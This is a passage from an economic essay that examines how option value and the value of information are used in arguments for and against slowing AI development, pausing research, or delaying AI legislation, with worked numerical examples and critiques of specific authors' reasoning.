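He also does not treat the value of learning as decisive. He writes that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. He still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause development altogether. His essays contain none of the four faults, but they give no estimate of how much a year or two of research would reduce the risk.

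Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes the length of the slowdown. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. They do not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

If they are right, the case for delay could be weaker or stronger. Suppose each period of waiting in the running example forgoes another 20. Waiting then gains 20 if the truth emerges after one period, breaks even after two and loses 20 after three. So slow learning is a reason against waiting if releasing the technology without news is a good bet. But if the bad outcome has a probability of 0.3, releasing without news is a bad bet, and the developer should hold back however long the news takes. Lifland's position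 requires something closer to this second case, where the argument for delay rests mostly on the size of the danger.

He also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible "in order to buy time and signal seriousness to China," and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. This plan has the structure of an option, because the later decision depends on what the negotiators learn, but they would learn whether China will agree, not whether the technology is safe. Signalling has a separate benefit, which would exist even if the US already knew how China would respond.

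Others thought the practical steps too small to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. He finds this far too short. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who doesn't know where the edge is and should stop the car instead of slowing down a little.

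A short wait can be worthwhile if a test finishes in time and the company will act on a bad result. If research resumes after 14 days whatever the test results, the wait is worth only P. The fog comparison is an argument for avoiding a danger, and it would apply even if stopping never revealed where the edge is.

### The industrial revolution objection

In online debates about an AI pause, some advocates give the value of information and option value as two reasons for delay. This invites double counting, since quasi-option value is itself a value of information. But naming both reasons isn't double counting unless the advocate also adds their values together, and "option value" might instead mean the simple option value of being free to act later, which is separate.

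One such argument is that more time to study AI would make society less likely to end up permanently with a mediocre future. On this view, a 2 per cent better chance of an excellent future is worth far more than reaching it ten years sooner. The case for waiting here at least rests on comparing the gain with the loss from delay, rather than on option value being positive.

The result depends heavily on how the advocate values later years. Suppose delay raises the chance of an excellent future from 50 to 52 per cent, and the alternative is worth nothing. If every year counts equally, a ten-year delay is worthwhile when the excellent future would last more than 260 years without the delay. But if the future is endless and the advocate discounts it at 1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay lowers its present value by about 9.5 per cent, which outweighs the better odds.

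An opponent might reply that every large change is hard to reverse, so the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution and most other progress. This is a good objection to a rule of postponing any large irreversible change because postponement has an option value. Such a rule would stop the developer from going ahead however large the early benefit.

The industrial revolution is a weaker objection to comparing A with L. In that case, A probably included very large benefits, and people in the eighteenth century had few ways to learn about industrialization's distant effects without industrializing. If so, L was little higher than P, and the comparison would have favoured going ahead. An advocate of delaying AI can accept this and argue that today's researchers can learn much more in advance. Industrialization's good results on the whole also don't settle what would have been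 reasonable beforehand, since a bad bet can still be won.

### Waiting to pass AI laws

Option value can also support less caution about AI. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argued that legislators have a real option because they can regulate AI now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. Waiting postpones legislation while companies continue to release and use AI.

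He quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who say that a firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and deferring the decision, not between adopting and never adopting it. That is the right comparison, A with L. But he then wrongly says that a new regulation's total value includes "both its immediate net benefits and the value of preserving future regulatory flexibility."

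Passing the regulation uses up some of that flexibility, so the value of flexibility should count in favor of waiting. Suppose a law passed now would be worth 70, and waiting to see what problems arise would be worth 90. Adding a flexibility value of 20 to the law would raise it to 90 and make the two look equal. He adds the value to the wrong option rather than counting it twice. This is probably a slip in wording, because his conclusion requires flexibility to count against passing a law early.

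Rinehart comes close to arguing that because waiting has value, it is best to wait. He says that with new technologies it is "often" best to wait, and he doesn't estimate the harm that AI might do in the meantime. However, he offers a reason to think that harm would be limited. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already apply to AI, and points to existing consumer protection and product recall powers. If those tools work, a year without a new law does less harm.

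Rinehart has a stronger case than many advocates of slower development for saying that waiting will inform the decision, because people keep using AI while legislators wait, so problems can appear. But legislators learn about some harms only after people have suffered them. Rinehart adds that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention." This can be true only if detection comes early enough to prevent the disaster. In the earlier example, any release of the technology did all the damage, so a trial revealed the truth too late to help.

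The value of not legislating also depends on how hard it is to undo a law. Legislatures can amend or repeal a law, unlike a release that nobody can recall, but companies can't recover what they have already spent on complying. Legislators would give up less flexibility by passing a law with an expiry date. Rinehart himself notes that businesses see the legislators' option as regulatory uncertainty, which they will pay to reduce. A full comparison would include that cost of waiting.

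### A company's option to launch general AI

Economists have also used real options to study when a company would launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, model a firm that spends a constant amount on research and watches the profit it could make by launching its current system. Breakthroughs make this profit jump up at random times, and backlashes, such as consumer hostility or new regulations, make it jump down. At each moment the firm can launch, continue its research or give up.

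The firm is risk-neutral, so risk aversion plays no part. The model follows Dixit and Pindyck's theory, but the "option value" that Gries and Naudé write as $F$ is the value of the whole right to launch. It corresponds to the 773 dollars in the widget example, not the 173 dollars the firm gained by waiting. Adding $F$ to the profit from launching would be a mistake, because the firm can collect only one of them.

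Gries and Naudé conclude that developing AGI may take too long and cost too much for most private firms, which would leave it to governments and a few large corporations. This result is about investment, not social caution. They mention warnings that AGI could wipe out humanity, but in their model, harm to other people matters only if it affects the firm's profits.

The difference can reverse the decision. Suppose a company in the running example would bear only a tenth of the loss, 40 instead of 400. Releasing now is worth 20 + 90 − 4 = 106 to the company and waiting for news is worth 90, so it releases at once, although society would gain 20 if it waited. The company's quasi-option value is only 4, because most of the benefit of the news goes to other people.

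Earlier real-options studies of environmental investment typically limited each firm's losses to what that firm had at stake. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build AGI, the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone depends on how fast companies deploy the technology. Uncertainty still gives each company a reason to wait and avoid costly errors, but competition pushes it to go first.

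Waiting also means different things in these models. Gries and Naudé's firm continues its research while it waits, so the model does not support delaying research that is itself dangerous. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm that waits can see how AI in general improves, but it must pay for a pilot to learn anything about how AI would work in its own organization. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but they show that "waiting" has to be defined before anyone can say what a firm would learn from it.

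### Caution without learning

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones makes a case for caution that does not depend on keeping options open. He imagines a society that chooses how many years, $T$, to use a very powerful AI. In each year of use, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$ and there is a probability $\delta$ of human extinction. After $T$ years, consumption per person is $c_0e^{gT}$ and the probability of survival is $e^{-\delta T}$.

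Society should continue until

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that it is about 6 in the United States today. As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less utility, so a year of life becomes worth more dollars and the gamble becomes less attractive. How fast this happens depends on relative risk aversion, $\gamma$.

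With growth of 10 per cent a year and an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, Jones finds the following best choices.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead, society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones says these risk figures are made up, but they show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

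In this simple model, all the growth and risk happen at once and society makes one decision. Nobody learns anything, so quasi-option value is zero. The much greater caution at a risk aversion of 2 or 3 comes from the shape of the utility function. Jones doesn't call this option value, and someone who cited his results as evidence for the option value of delaying AI would be confusing risk aversion with the value of learning.

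Learning could still be very valuable in such a model. Suppose relative risk aversion is 1, the annual extinction risk is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent, and society could find out which at no cost before using the AI. If it found out, it would use the AI for 40 years at the lower risk and not at all at the higher one. If it didn't, its best choice would be to use the AI for about seven and a half years. The informed plan is worth as much as a certain, permanent rise in consumption of about 42 per cent, and the uninformed plan as much as a rise of about 4 per cent.

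This extra gain does come from learning, although risk aversion affects its size.

### Sound arguments for and against delay

People have applied the idea of an option to several different acts, and not always in favour of slower AI.

| Text | Irreversible act | Reason to wait | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument about extinction | Letting humanity die out | Survivors may learn whether the future is good | Dixit–Pindyck value |
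| *Pacing the Frontier* | Letting AI research outrun control | Society may later need to slow down | Dixit–Pindyck value |
| Amodei | Building models with critical capabilities | Research on current models may reveal or reduce dangers | Quasi-option value and preparation |
| Rinehart | Passing an AI law | Problems may become clearer | Dixit–Pindyck value |
| Gries and Naudé | Launching AGI | Expected profit may change | Value of the whole real option |
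| Jones | Using AI that may cause extinction | None, since nobody learns | Risk aversion |

A law that delays the release of AI keeps one choice open and limits another, so neither side can settle the debate by pointing out that its preferred form of waiting has option value.

A sound case for delay compares waiting for news with releasing now, and counts each effect once. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe, $D$ the loss it would cause, $s$ the share of dangerous systems that tests would catch and $b$ the benefit of early release. If a developer without news would release the system later anyway, and the tests raise no false alarms, waiting is better when

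$$s\,p\,D > b.$$

In the running example, this means that 40$s$ must exceed 20. An advocate of delay must therefore argue that the possible loss is large, that someone will hold back a system that fails the test, and above all that $s$ is high enough. Amodei's claim about what people can learn from current models is relevant to $s$. If hardening or better alignment would also reduce the danger during the delay, the advocate should recalculate P and L with the lower danger instead of adding a separate sum.

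Competitors can weaken this case, but they don't always defeat it. If a rival might release an equally safe system while the developer waits, society gets 70 from that release, the same as from the developer's own, so waiting can't make society worse off than releasing at once. If the rival is less careful and its system has a 0.2 probability of the bad outcome, its release is worth only 20 to society. Waiting is then worse than releasing at once if the chance that this rival goes first exceeds about 29 per cent. This gives advocates of delay a good reason to seek coordination, as Lifland and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* do.

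An opponent of delay can make a sound case while accepting that waiting has option value. They can accept a quasi-option value of 40 and argue that the early benefit is 45. Or they can accept the benefit of 20 and argue that tests would catch fewer than half of the dangerous systems, perhaps because the most important faults appear only in wide use. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* lists faster growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. It also objects that "pacing" is vague and could mean many different policies, which makes it hard to estimate what we would lose or learn under any of them.

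Cures may be the most important item on that list. Jones finds that most of the caution in his results can disappear if AI also reduces mortality, because longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

People who die while a cure is delayed can't be brought back, so delay causes irreversible losses too. If the early benefit of 20 already includes their lives, an opponent of delay should not deduct more for the permanence of the loss. The loss from waiting without news, P − A, which is −20 in the running example, is also the forgone early benefit, so deducting both would reduce the balance from +20 to zero.
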